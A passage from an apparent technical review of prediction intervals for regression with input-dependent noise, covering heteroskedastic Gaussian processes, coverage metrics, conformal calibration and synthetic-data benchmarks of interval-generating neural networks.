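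This sampling is so slow that Patil, Gramacy and colleagues (2026), in *Vecchia approximated Bayesian heteroskedastic Gaussian processes*, describe about 100 observations as barely feasible. Later methods mostly replaced it with optimisation. In 2007, Kersting and colleagues estimated a single most likely set of noise levels from the errors of a preliminary fit. In 2011, Lázaro-Gredilla and Titsias proposed a variational method, which searches a simpler family of distributions for the closest match to the true distribution of curves and noise levels.

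Estimating noise from single errors is hard even when the mean is known. If r is the true variance at an input and e is the error there, e²/r follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Its logarithm averages −1.27, so ln e² + 1.27 is an unbiased estimate of ln r. But this estimate has a standard deviation of 2.2, so a variance estimated from one error can easily be wrong by a factor of nine. Potter and colleagues smooth these estimates over neighbouring inputs, refit the mean with the resulting variances and repeat.

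Camporeale (2018), in *Accuracy-Reliability Cost Function for Empirical Variance Estimation*, combined a Gaussian process with a neural network, two model types that are usually compared with each other. The Gaussian process assumes constant noise and predicts the mean, and the small neural network learns the standard deviation at each input from the errors. The network's loss rewards accurate predictive distributions and penalises errors that, after division by the predicted standard deviation, do not look normally distributed over the whole sample. The estimated noise does not improve the mean because the two are fitted separately.

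### Repeated observations

Replicates, or repeated observations at the same input, give direct evidence of noise because f is the same for all of them. The sample variance of ten replicates is typically off from the true variance by a factor of about 1.6, compared with about nine for a single squared residual. Replicates are common in computer simulations with random elements, because a researcher can run the simulation again at the same input.

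Replicates also reduce computation. With n observations, the prediction formulas require factorising an n × n matrix, which takes time proportional to n³, so ten times as many observations take about a thousand times as long. In *Practical heteroskedastic Gaussian process modeling for large simulation experiments*, Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski (2016) showed that the likelihood depends only on the number, mean and variance of the replicates at each distinct input. Computing it from these summaries gives exactly the same answer, and the time grows with the cube of the number of distinct inputs instead of the number of observations. In one test with 100 distinct inputs and about 2,500 observations, this was more than 4,000 times faster.

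Stochastic kriging, an earlier method, estimates each noise variance from replicates alone, and at least ten per input are recommended. Binois and colleagues fit the mean and a smooth log-variance curve together, so inputs with a single observation can also help estimate the noise. They tested this on 133 measurements of acceleration in simulated motorcycle crashes, taken at 94 distinct times. Over 300 random splits, the average negative log density on test data fell from 4.59 with constant noise to 4.26 with varying noise. The most likely and variational versions of the varying-noise Gaussian process both scored 4.32. The squared error of the predicted mean was the same with constant and varying noise, so the improvement came from the predicted spread.

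Their method uses a single best estimate of the noise curve and ignores the uncertainty in it. Its running time also still grows with the cube of the number of distinct inputs, which can be very large.

### Approximations for large datasets

One family of approximations summarises the function by its values at m chosen inputs, called inducing points, which reduces the computation to roughly nm² operations. *Large-scale Heteroscedastic Regression via Gaussian Process* (Liu, Ong and Cai, 2018) applies inducing points to a model with separate processes for the mean and the log noise variance.

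The Vecchia approximation works with neighbours instead. Any joint probability density can be written as a product in which each observation depends on all earlier ones:

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Vecchia's method keeps at most m earlier observations in each factor, usually the nearest. Each factor is then a small Gaussian process prediction that takes about m³ operations, for a total of about nm³.

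Patil and colleagues tested their Vecchia method with ten neighbours against Liu and colleagues' method with ten inducing points on a one-dimensional problem. The Vecchia method was faster and more accurate. However, setting both numbers to ten favours the Vecchia method, because it uses a separate set of neighbours for each observation, while the same ten inducing points must describe the whole curve.

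Keeping too few neighbours can also harm coverage. Potter and colleagues used 5,000 observations along one input, with 20 neighbours each, and aimed for 95% coverage. They found average coverage of 73% to 84% for constant noise and 87% to 94% for varying noise. They attribute the shortfall to errors in the approximation or in the fitting.

### Nine million lake simulations

Like Goldberg and colleagues, Patil and colleagues averaged over many plausible noise curves, but they used a faster sampler. Goldberg's sampler updated noise levels one at a time, whereas the new method, bhetGP, proposes a complete smooth noise curve at each step and moves it closer to the current curve until it is acceptable. On the motorcycle data, bhetGP took 7 seconds, compared with 263 for a one-at-a-time sampler.

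They combined this sampler with the replicate formulas and the Vecchia approximation to model forecasts for Falling Creek Reservoir in Virginia. A lake simulator had predicted water temperature at ten depths, up to 30 days ahead, from 968 starting days, which gave 290,400 distinct inputs. Repeating this for each of 31 weather forecasts gave about nine million runs. The spread among runs generally grew with the forecast horizon, especially near the surface. Storing the full covariance matrix for the n distinct inputs would take about 675 gigabytes. With m = 50 neighbours, the Vecchia approximation reduces the leading term in the computation from n³ to nm³, by a factor of roughly 670,000.

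Patil and colleagues compared bhetGP with a method that Holthuijzen and colleagues had built for the same simulations in 2024. That method also used a Vecchia approximation, but it fitted the mean and the noise separately and did not average over plausible noise curves. Patil and colleagues held out all runs at a random fifth of the distinct inputs and repeated the test 30 times. The coverage of bhetGP was close to its 90% target. The 2024 method's coverage was always below the target, even though its intervals were wider on average.

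In the main comparison, both methods used a deliberately high estimate of the noise, the 95th percentile of its estimated distribution. Using an average estimate instead changed bhetGP's results little, although coverage occasionally fell short of the 95% and 99% targets. The other method, which uses separate fitting, had relied heavily on the high estimate. With the average estimate, its 90% intervals missed about half of the held-out runs in an example covering two days.

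The conditions suited bhetGP because every input had 31 replicates and random splitting left most held-out inputs close to training inputs, such as one at the same depth a day earlier. The test shows that the method can estimate varying noise at this scale, but it does not measure coverage of real lake temperatures or of conditions outside the simulated range.

### Noise without replicates

Results are worse when every input is different. Potter and colleagues ran the software of Binois and colleagues on simulated data without replicates, which they acknowledge is not its main intended use. With one input, its 95% intervals contained about 75% of observations with 100 training points and 94% to 96% with 1,000. With two inputs, average coverage ranged from 52% to 87% and was lower on the finer grid than on the coarser one. Its fitted mean was the most accurate of the three methods' in these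 two-input tests, so the predicted spread must have been too small.

Their own method did better, with coverage of 86% to 93% on the same two-input problems. Coverage was still too low because the method treats the estimated noise as exact. On the largest grid, which required too much computation for the software of Binois and colleagues, the method reduced the error of the mean by 23% to 30% compared with constant noise. Giving noisy observations less weight can therefore improve the centre of an interval as well as its width.

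Scatter in a group of observations may reflect high noise or a function that varies quickly there. Repeated observations at the same input distinguish the two, but single observations may not, especially in a small sample.

### Where the assumptions help and where they fail

A Gaussian process suits small datasets because it has few settings to fit. With one input and constant noise, it has three, compared with 202 weights in an interval network with one hidden layer of 50 units. Varying noise reduces this advantage, as seen in the 75% coverage with 100 points.

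How much the intervals widen away from the data also depends on the kernel. In the two-point example, the half-width at x = 2 is 2.04 with a length-scale of 0.5, 1.66 with a length-scale of 1, and 1.05 with a length-scale of 3. Two observations give little evidence about which length-scale is right. Kernel choice matters most beyond the data, where a 2026 engineering benchmark, discussed later, tested it.

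A second process for the noise can underestimate it beyond the training range. In the running example, the log noise variance averages −4.45 over the training range, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.11. If the second process has a prior mean of −4.45, its central estimate of the noise standard deviation returns towards 0.11 beyond x = 2, although the true value is 0.80 at x = 2 and still rising. The total variance can still grow, but only because of uncertainty about f and the noise level.

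*Approximate Inference for Nonstationary Heteroscedastic Gaussian process Regression* (2014) lets both the noise variance and the signal variance change with the input, so the kernel no longer behaves the same everywhere. This suits functions that are nearly flat in one region and vary strongly in another, but either variance can then account for the same scatter in the data.

The standard formulas also assume normal noise, so their intervals are symmetric even when the noise is skewed. Wang and Neal (2012), in *Gaussian Process Regression with Heteroscedastic or Non-Gaussian Residuals*, avoid this by adding an unobserved input w that takes a separate random value for each observation. Where the function changes steeply with w, the observations scatter widely, and where it curves with w, their distribution can be skewed. In their experiments, this model was generally nearly as good as a Goldberg-type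 model when the noise was normal, and better when it was not.

The problem gets harder with more inputs, because estimating local noise requires nearby observations. If the data are spread evenly, a region spanning a tenth of each input's range contains a tenth of the observations when there is one input, but only one in a hundred million when there are eight. Giving each input its own length-scale helps, because the model can then nearly ignore inputs that have little effect. Binois and colleagues also offer a version for higher dimensions that sets the noise length-scales to a common multiple of those for the mean, which leaves one extra number to fit instead of eight. They tested their method on an inventory simulator with eight inputs, using 1,000 distinct training points and an average of about five runs at each. The varying-noise models clearly outscored the constant-noise ones on held-out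 points, so eight inputs are manageable when replicates are available.

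## Checking intervals against ideal coverage and correcting them on held-out data

The ideal interval is unknown for real data, so a test can only compare intervals with observations. Coverage is easy to compute this way, but estimating it well takes many cases. Held-out observations can also be used to correct intervals that are too narrow or too wide overall. The usual test and the usual correction both average over all inputs, so intervals that pass the test or have been corrected can still be too narrow for some inputs and too wide for others.

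### How precisely a test set measures coverage

If a method's true coverage is 95% and the n test cases are independent, PICP has the same standard error as in a training batch of n examples:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / n).

That is 0.039 for 31 test cases, 0.022 for 100 and 0.007 for 1,000.

A test set of 31 cases is realistic. The benchmark that Hernández-Lobato and Adams set up in 2015, which many later papers adopted, holds out a tenth of each of ten datasets, and its yacht dataset has only 308 cases. With 31 test cases, PICP can be 93.5% or 96.8% but nothing in between. Intervals with a true coverage of exactly 95% would capture all 31 observations in about one test set in five, and 28 or fewer (a PICP of 90.3% or less) about as often.

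The benchmark repeats the random split 20 times and averages the results. The 20 test sets of 31 cases give 620 results, but these come from at most 308 different cases, so the repetition helps less than it seems to. An 80% chance of detecting that true coverage is 93% rather than 95%, at the 5% significance level, requires about 1,000 independent test cases.

### Coverage at many target levels

A coverage plot shows the observed coverage at many target levels, such as 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. For a well-calibrated method, the points lie near the diagonal. Ensembles and Gaussian processes predict a whole distribution, so a user can compute their intervals at any level, while a network trained to output 95% bounds gives only one point on the plot.

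Checking coverage at the extra levels can reveal an error that barely shows at 95%. In the running example, the constant-noise Gaussian process's 95% intervals contain 93% of observations, which is close to the target, but its 50% intervals contain about 70% because they are much too wide for inputs with less noise.

A calibration plot that lies on the diagonal is evidence that coverage matches the target on average over inputs, but not that it matches at each input. A method that pools its errors from all inputs and uses that one distribution everywhere will have the right average coverage at every target level, even though its intervals have the same width at every x.

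Several metrics condense the comparison with ideal coverage into one number. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, compared 13 metrics on 26 datasets and found that many gave conflicting results for the same correction, so a researcher could pick the most favourable one. They judged two metrics the most dependable. A smaller comparison in 2024, with four metrics and four synthetic datasets, had favoured a third, the calibration score, which measures distance from the diagonal of a coverage plot.

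Both metrics that Wibbeke and colleagues recommend have weaknesses when noise varies. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) sorts test cases into bins by predicted standard deviation, then compares the predictions with the actual size of the errors in each bin. The constant-noise Gaussian process predicts a standard deviation of 0.358 for every case, which is also the overall size of its errors, so it would get a nearly perfect ENCE score. The other metric, the coverage width-based criterion, is closely related to the 2011 LUBE loss and shares its flaw of giving the best possible score to intervals of zero width. Its penalty also jumps at the target coverage, so with 31 test cases, going from one miss to two more than doubles the penalty factor.

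### The interval score as a test metric

Mean width is useful for comparing methods with the same coverage, but a method can lower it by moving misses to noisy inputs. The interval score avoids this by adding a penalty for each miss, which at α = 0.05 is 40 times the distance from the observation to the interval.

The score is in the units of the predicted variable, so noisy inputs dominate its average. In the running example, the noisiest quarter of the inputs contributes 58% of the ideal interval's score. Doubling the ideal interval's width for the quarter of inputs within 0.5 of zero, where noise is low, would raise the average score by only about 1%. A low average score is therefore weak evidence that the intervals are good at low-noise inputs.

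The table shows how three intervals from earlier sections score on the running example: the ideal interval, the one with the smallest mean width at 95% marginal coverage, and the one from a constant-noise Gaussian process.

| Interval | Marginal coverage | Coverage at x = ±2 | Mean width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 95% | 95% | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Minimum-width | 95% | 82.5% | 0.93 | 1.36 |
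| Constant-noise Gaussian process | 93% | 62% | 1.40 | 2.29 |

Marginal coverage cannot distinguish the ideal interval from the minimum-width one. With 100 test cases, it would not reliably distinguish either from the Gaussian process's interval, whose coverage shortfall of two percentage points is about one standard error. Mean width ranks the minimum-width interval first, ahead of the ideal one. Coverage at x = ±2 ranks all three correctly, but measuring it requires many observations at those inputs, and it does not show that the Gaussian process's interval is seven times too wide at x = ±0.5.

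The interval score also ranks them correctly, and computing it doesn't require knowing the noise. But scores vary so much from case to case that it would take roughly 800 test cases for the difference between 1.25 and 1.36 to reach twice its standard error, even with both intervals scored on the same cases. The score also doesn't show where an interval is wrong.

### Why coverage at every input cannot be guaranteed

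Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that guaranteeing coverage at each input, for every possible distribution, requires intervals of infinite expected length. Such a guarantee is therefore not a practical remedy.

A training set of 1,000 cases will miss a region that contains one in a million inputs 99.9% of the time. If y has an ordinary distribution everywhere else but is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000,000 inside the region, the method needs intervals about 950,000 long there to keep its guarantee. But its training data almost always look the same as they would if y had an ordinary distribution inside the region too, so it has to give the same huge intervals even when y does. The argument works for any region that small and for any range of y, so the expected length has no limit.

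As Barber and colleagues note, methods can still approach the right coverage at each input as data accumulate if the distribution changes smoothly with x. A finite-sample guarantee is also possible for a restricted set of groups, such as all patients within a certain distance of a given patient. Barber and colleagues built a method that gives this guarantee, and how much it widens the intervals depends on how complicated the set of groups is. Researchers have since tried other compromises. Zhang and Candès, for example, get approximate guarantees by assuming that the errors come from a mixture of distributions, according to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025).

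### Finding inputs where coverage fails

Without a guarantee, a user has to look for failures. The simplest check is to sort test cases into bins by input and compute coverage in each. In the running example, the minimum-width interval has about 87% coverage in the noisiest quarter of the inputs. This shortfall is more than five standard errors with 1,000 test cases, which put 250 in that bin, but less than two with 100 test cases.

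Binning by input becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Splitting each of eight inputs in half makes 256 bins, so 1,000 test cases leave an average of about four in each. Binning by interval width doesn't require choosing inputs, and it works well for minimum-width intervals because the widest are the ones with too little coverage. It fails for intervals of constant width, which can't be sorted by width.

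Another approach is to report the coverage of the worst subgroup. This estimate is biased downward, because the lowest of many noisy estimates is usually too low. If ten groups of 100 cases each have a true coverage of exactly 95%, the lowest measured coverage will typically be about 91%. Worst-slab coverage increases this bias because it searches many slices of the input space.

In December 2025 Braun and colleagues proposed a different check, the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT). Each test case gets a label kᵢ, which is 1 if the interval contained the observation and 0 if it did not. A classifier then predicts this label from the input x. If coverage is 1 − α at every input, x contains no information about the label, and no classifier can do better in the long run than always predicting 1 − α.

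The version they recommend, L₁-ERT, is the average over test cases of

sign(h(xᵢ) − (1 − α)) × (kᵢ − (1 − α)),

where h(xᵢ) is the classifier's estimate of the coverage at xᵢ. Cross-validation ensures that the classifier never trains on the case it is judging. Where true coverage is 82.5% and the classifier correctly predicts less than 95%, the average contribution is 0.95 − 0.825 = 0.125. If the classifier is on the right side of the target everywhere, the result estimates the average absolute gap between conditional coverage and the target. For the intervals in the table, this gap is 0 for the ideal interval, 0.042 for the minimum-width one and 0.084 for the Gaussian process. The measure also splits into parts for too much and too little coverage, which for the Gaussian process are about 0.031 and 0.053.

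Braun and colleagues tested it on data with eight inputs, of which only the first affected the noise. They compared constant-width intervals with ideal ones on 1,500 test cases, with a coverage target of 90%.

| Measure | Constant-width intervals | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| L₁-ERT (true values 0.098 and 0) | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| Average coverage gap across clusters of inputs | 0.016 | 0.014 |
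| Coverage in the worst slab | 74% | 79% |
| Correlation of coverage with interval width | 0.000 | 0.019 |

Only the ERT measures correctly distinguished the two cases. The clusters were too coarse to detect the problem. The search for the worst slab reported a serious failure even in the ideal intervals, and it still performed poorly with 50,000 test points.

Classifier errors can only lower ERT's expected value, so ERT tends to underestimate the problem. A clearly positive value is therefore good evidence of a failure, but a value near zero is weak evidence that coverage is right everywhere. The size of the underestimate depends on the classifier. On eight real datasets, LightGBM, a standard tree-based classifier, recovered about twice as much of the gap as the cluster-based method.

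### Why one test set is not enough

All these checks treat the trained model as fixed. A different training sample would have given different intervals, which matters when comparing methods rather than judging one finished model.

Sluijterman and colleagues show the problem with a straight line through the origin, y = ax + ε. Suppose a procedure gives a perfect 95% confidence interval for the slope a. In any one dataset, that interval either contains the true slope or misses it, so the confidence interval for the mean is right at every x or wrong at every x. Its coverage across test points is therefore 100% or 0%, not 95%. Adding test points doesn't help, because they all share the same error in the estimated slope. A network's errors at different inputs are less closely linked, but the problem remains. Prediction intervals partly hide the problem because independent noise often makes up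 most of their width.

A good PICP can also result from two errors that cancel, such as too much noise variance and too little model uncertainty. Sluijterman and colleagues therefore propose testing on simulated data, where the true curve and noise are available. The procedure keeps the inputs fixed, simulates new observations 100 times and retrains the method each time. At each x it then averages the exact probability that a new observation falls inside the interval,

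Φ((U(x) − f(x)) / σ(x)) − Φ((L(x) − f(x)) / σ(x)),

over the 100 runs. The final score is the average squared gap between this coverage and the target. It equals the squared error in average coverage plus the variance of coverage across inputs, and PICP can only detect the first part.

One experiment used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 + x² and compared 90% intervals from two methods that assume constant noise. One was a bootstrap ensemble, and the other was Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units in a single network and uses the spread of the resulting predictions as its model uncertainty. The bootstrap had a better average PICP (0.86 against 0.83) but a worse squared gap (0.011 against 0.005). Dropout's average shortfall of 0.07, when squared, accounts for nearly all of its squared gap, so its coverage was about equally low everywhere, while the bootstrap had too much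 coverage at some inputs and far too little at others.

For a more realistic test, they fitted one random forest to the Boston housing prices and another to its squared errors, and treated these as the true mean and variance. Average coverage was again close to the 80% target in most simulations, but the intervals for almost every house were too wide or too narrow. Coverage for a house typically missed the target by about 18 percentage points with the bootstrap and 17 with dropout. A weakness of this design is that the results depend on the assumed mean, variance and noise. Predictions from shallow random forests change in steps, and the simulated noise was normal, which noise in real house prices need not be.

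### Rankings that change with the training sample

In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (April 2026) measured how much results depend on the training sample. They used five datasets, one synthetic and four real. For each dataset, they drew 50 random training sets at each of up to five sizes, from 30 to 500 cases, and trained six methods on each set. They kept each dataset's test set fixed, so the variation came from the training data and the randomness of training.

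With 50 training cases from the synthetic dataset and a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage was 0.047 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.169 for SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the weights that a network passes through late in training. It was 0.039 for Bayes by Backprop, which learns a distribution for each weight. Coverage in a single SWAG experiment could easily be 72% or nearly 100%. Dropout's coverage averaged 69%, and its standard deviation was about twice the binomial standard error for the 360 test cases.

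Rankings also changed with the amount of data. Zhan and colleagues ranked methods by the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the observation. On the synthetic data, the probability that dropout outperformed a deep ensemble rose from 0.01 with 30 training cases to 1.00 with 50. On the building energy data, this probability fell from 1.00 with 50 cases to 0.02 with 200. On the concrete strength data, it was still 0.45 with 200 cases.

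Even a clear difference in average performance may not appear in a single experiment. With 50 training cases from the synthetic dataset, dropout was better on average by 0.015, but it would have only a 72% chance of coming out ahead in a new experiment. Raising that chance to 80% took at least 200 training cases.

Many of the networks in the study had memorised their training data, so the methods might rank differently with better regularisation. The single mean-and-variance network had almost zero coverage with 50 cases, and the deep ensemble reached only 56% on the synthetic data with 500 cases.

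The other oddity is that conformal prediction's average coverage fell to 59% on the concrete data with 500 training cases, although its guarantee should have kept it at about 90%. Chance cannot explain a gap that large. Most likely, the fixed test set differed systematically from the training cases. The synthetic test set was the final 30% of the file, and splitting an ordered file of real data the same way would create such a difference. The concrete rankings may therefore partly reflect a shift between training and test data.

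### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is the standard way to correct coverage with held-out data, and it works with any model. It sets aside m calibration cases before training. The trained model predicts each of them, and the size of each error, |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|, becomes that case's score. With the scores in increasing order, the method takes the one in position

k = (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up,

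and uses it as the half-width of every future interval.

This gives the same width at all inputs. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, replaced the score with one that starts from a trained interval:

Eᵢ = max(L(xᵢ) − yᵢ, yᵢ − U(xᵢ)).

The score is the distance from the observation to the nearest bound, with a negative sign if the observation lies inside the interval. The method subtracts the score in position k from every lower bound and adds it to every upper bound, so the intervals shrink if that score is negative.

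For example, with nine calibration cases and an 80% target, k = 0.8 × 10 = 8. The point prediction is the midpoint of each interval.

| Trained interval | Observation | Error of the midpoint | Score E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 | 10.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 9 to 11 | 11.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 19 to 21 | 19.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 29 to 31 | 30.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 14 to 16 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 40 to 50 | 47.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
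| 40 to 50 | 50.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 60 to 70 | 61.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| 50 to 60 | 60.9 | 5.9 | 0.9 |

The trained intervals contain only five of the nine observations. The eighth-smallest midpoint error is 5.5, so ordinary split conformal prediction gives every interval a width of 11. The eighth-smallest E is 0.5, so conformalised quantile regression widens each trained interval by 0.5 on each side. The narrow intervals are then 3 wide and the wide ones 11.

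### The guarantee and its condition

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the nine cases in the example and a new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. The corrected interval contains the new observation exactly when that score is no larger than the eighth-smallest calibration score. Without ties, this happens for ranks 1 through 8, or 80% of the time.

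Marginal coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(m + 1). Proving this requires no assumption about the noise or the quality of the model. A 95% target requires at least 19 calibration cases, because with fewer, k is larger than m and the interval must be infinite.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive days of a time series usually are not. Calibration and test cases from different populations are usually not exchangeable either, and coverage on those test cases can fall well below the target.

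The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, so coverage with any one set may be lower. With 100 calibration cases and a 95% target, coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.022 across calibration sets and is below 95% for about 44% of them. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is 0.007. These values match the standard errors of PICP on test sets of the same size, so correcting intervals with a small calibration set is as imprecise as checking them on a small test set.

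Romano and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets with a 90% target. A network trained with pinball loss on all the training data averaged 88.5% coverage. With half the training data reserved for calibration, coverage was 90.05% and mean width fell from 1.49 to 1.40. They suggest two reasons for the unexpected drop in width: the correction shrinks intervals that are too wide, and they could tune the quantile levels freely because calibration restores coverage. Ordinary split conformal prediction with a network gave a mean width of 2.16.

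They also tested an older method that divides each error by a predicted error size and ranks the resulting scores. Its intervals had a mean width of 1.81. They argue that this method is weak because it learns error sizes from the training data, where an overfitted network's errors are too small to show how the noise varies.

### Errors that calibration leaves in place

Conformal calibration changes overall coverage but can barely change how the misses are spread across the inputs. In the running example, it would turn the constant-noise Gaussian process's intervals into the constant-width band described earlier, which has 95% marginal coverage but only 69% coverage at x = ±2. The interval score would improve only from 2.29 to 2.24. The minimum-width interval already has 95% marginal coverage, so calibration would barely change it.

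Adding the same amount to every interval can make coverage vary with the input when it didn't before. Suppose a network has learned exactly how the noise varies but makes every interval 20% too narrow, so that coverage is about 88% at every input. Conformalised quantile regression would add about 0.065 to each side. Marginal coverage would then be 95%, but coverage would be 99.6% at x = ±0.5 and 90% at x = ±2. Multiplying every width by 1.25 would instead restore the ideal interval at every input. Which correction is better depends on the kind of error the network makes, which a user doesn't know in advance.

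### A safety margin when choosing among models

One way to choose λ is to train an interval network for each of several values and keep the one with the narrowest intervals among those that cover at least 95% of the validation data. This favours networks whose validation coverage is too high by luck, so the chosen network tends to cover less than 95% of new data.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Regression*, add a margin. Candidate j qualifies only if its validation coverage is at least

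1 − α + q × sⱼ / √n,

where n is the number of validation cases and sⱼ is the standard deviation of candidate j's capture indicator. The factor q comes from the distribution of the largest of several correlated normal variables, one per candidate, so it allows for the luckiest model in the set. Among the candidates that qualify, the procedure picks the one with the narrowest intervals.

With 1,000 validation cases and 90% confidence, a single candidate needs validation coverage of about 95.8%, and the best of 20 unrelated candidates needs about 96.5%. Real candidates tend to miss the same cases, so the requirement for the best of 20 is between these two values.

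In return, true marginal coverage reaches the target for about 90% of validation sets, which is a stronger guarantee than conformal prediction's coverage on average. The error in that probability grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. In tests on three synthetic and five real datasets, selection without the margin fell below the required 90% confidence on all eight. One version of the margin met the requirement on every dataset, but the version given above fell short on some of the real ones.

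The margin helps maintain only coverage averaged over all inputs, so the selected model's intervals can still miss mainly at noisy inputs. Chen and colleagues' training loss makes this less likely. It adds the squared width to λ times the squared distance of any miss, so both terms grow in the same proportion with the noise, as the two terms of the interval score do.

### Separate scales for noise and model uncertainty

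A single correction also treats both sources of width alike. If a model estimates noise well but underestimates model uncertainty, increasing the total width makes the interval too wide where data are plentiful and may leave it too narrow elsewhere. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, use two scale factors instead. Their interval extends from the point prediction by

γ₁ × (noise half-width) + γ₂ × (model half-width),

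with separate half-widths above and below. An ensemble trained on bootstrap resamples supplies the model half-widths. The noise half-widths come from quantile regression on the errors of the ensemble's prediction.

The procedure tries more than 4,000 values of the ratio λ = γ₂/γ₁, from 0 to 100. For each, it finds the smallest γ₁ that gives the required coverage on held-out data. It then keeps the ratio with the lowest pinball loss. Adding half-widths normally overstates the total half-width when errors are independent, as it does for QD-Ens, but the scale factors can compensate for this on average.

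Azizi and colleagues compared the methods on 17 real datasets at a 95% target, after rescaling all intervals to equal coverage on the test set. Intervals based only on noise were 28.3% wider than those from CLEAR, and intervals based only on model uncertainty were 17.5% wider. Much of the 28.3% difference came from CLEAR's better noise estimates. When the noise-only method, like CLEAR, used quantile regression on errors instead of on y, its intervals were only 3% wider than CLEAR's. Its pinball loss was still 9.4% higher, so the second scale factor improved the intervals by more than mean width alone shows.

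These models were mostly based on decision trees. In a separate test with neural networks, CLEAR combined the spread of a deep ensemble with noise estimates from simultaneous quantile regression. Its intervals were 28.6% narrower than the ensemble's and 13.4% narrower than those from quantile regression.

In their main experiments, Azizi and colleagues used the same held-out cases to choose the ratio and to set the coverage. This breaks the conformal guarantee, because the choice of ratio depends on the observations used for calibration. They prove a finite-sample guarantee for a modified version, and found similar gains when they used separate cases for the two steps.

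The fitted ratio can also indicate which kind of uncertainty matters more. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, it was 0.64 when the model had only two features and much of the variation in price therefore looked like noise. It was 14.45 with all the features. When the model had all the features but only a fifth of the training data, the ratio reached 100, the largest value the search allowed, so the best ratio may have been higher.

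## Experiments on synthetic data, where the ideal interval is known

In a synthetic experiment, the researcher chooses the curve and the noise distribution and then draws the data from them. The ideal bounds L*(x) and U*(x) are therefore available at every input, and so is the distance between them and the bounds that a method produces. Morales and Sheppard (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling to Reduce Epistemic Uncertainty Using Prediction Interval-Generation Neural Networks*, average

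|U*(x) − U(x)| + |L*(x) − L(x)|

over the input range. This is zero only if the interval is ideal everywhere. Marginal coverage offers no such assurance.

Experiments on synthetic data cannot show whether noise in real data resembles the noise the researcher chose. Most of the experiments below use normal noise whose spread changes smoothly, usually with one input. This suits methods that assume normal noise, and it makes the noise far easier to learn than if it depended on several inputs.

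### Normal and exponential noise with 200 training points

Pearce and colleagues paired the running example with a second problem that has the same curve and inputs, but where ε follows an exponential distribution with mean x². The noise has a long upper tail and is never negative, so every observation lies above the curve. The shortest 95% interval starts at the curve and ends 0.6x² above it. Its mean width is 0.80, compared with 0.98 for the equal-tailed interval.

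On both problems they trained single networks with the QD loss, a softened LUBE loss and the likelihood of a mean-and-variance network, using gradient descent and particle swarm optimisation for each. A particle swarm is a set of candidate weight settings that move towards the best settings found so far, so it doesn't need gradients of the loss. The swarm had ten particles and used five times as much computation as gradient descent.

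The table gives average coverage and mean width on 2,000 new points over ten repetitions, with a 95% target. "Excess" compares each mean width with that of the shortest interval that has the same coverage at every input, calculated from the true noise.

| Loss and training | Normal: coverage | Width | Excess | Exponential: coverage | Width | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBE, gradient descent | 90% | 1.16 | 32% | 91% | 0.80 | 25% |
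| LUBE, particle swarm | 91% | 1.13 | 25% | 92% | 0.93 | 38% |
| Mean and variance, gradient descent | 91% | 1.11 | 23% | 93% | 1.07 | 51% |
| Mean and variance, particle swarm | 93% | 1.00 | 3% | 95% | 0.99 | 24% |
| QD, gradient descent | 91% | 0.97 | 7% | 91% | 0.84 | 31% |
| QD, particle swarm | 91% | 1.07 | 18% | 93% | 0.98 | 38% |

The excess figures are rough because most of the coverages have a standard error of one percentage point, and at these levels a one-point change in coverage corresponds to a change in width of 3% to 5% or slightly more.

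Eleven of the twelve results fall short of 95% coverage, which Pearce and colleagues attribute to slight overfitting. The results also come from single networks, which do not account for model uncertainty. The QD penalty encouraged extra coverage, but too weakly to offset the difference in coverage between training data and new data.

Under normal noise, the mean-and-variance network has the best result in the table, 93% coverage with a width of 1.00, but only when trained with particle swarm optimization. When trained with gradient descent, it has the same coverage as QD but wider intervals. These results only partly support the usual expectation that a normal model does best on normal noise.

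Exponential noise should put the normal model at a disadvantage. Even with exactly the right mean and standard deviation, its symmetric interval would have a mean width of 1.05, much of it wasted below the curve. When trained by gradient descent, the normal model had a mean width of 1.07, compared with 0.84 for QD. Its higher coverage, 93% against 91%, would justify only about 10% more width, but its intervals were 27% wider. When trained with a particle swarm, however, the normal model had a width of 0.99 and covered 95%, while QD had nearly the same width and covered 93%. The case for QD under skewed noise therefore depends on using gradient descent, as almost everyone does to train networks.

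On both problems, the mean-and-variance network had a better likelihood when trained by gradient descent than by particle swarm, but lower coverage and wider intervals. This may be because precise predictions near x = 0, where the noise almost vanishes, greatly increase the likelihood, while those inputs contribute very little to mean width.

All these figures are averages over inputs, which could also be computed on real data. Pearce and colleagues relied on plots of typical runs to show how far the intervals were from the ideal bounds. In these plots, the mean-and-variance network came very close to the ideal bounds under normal noise but did poorly under exponential noise. QD followed the bounds reasonably well under both kinds of noise but missed them where data were sparse. Since the inputs were uniform, "sparse" probably refers to the noisy ends of the range, where the observations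 spread out vertically. Between x = 1.5 and x = 2 there are about 25 training points, and on average only 0.6 of them should lie above the ideal upper bound, so a network has almost no data there from which to learn that bound.

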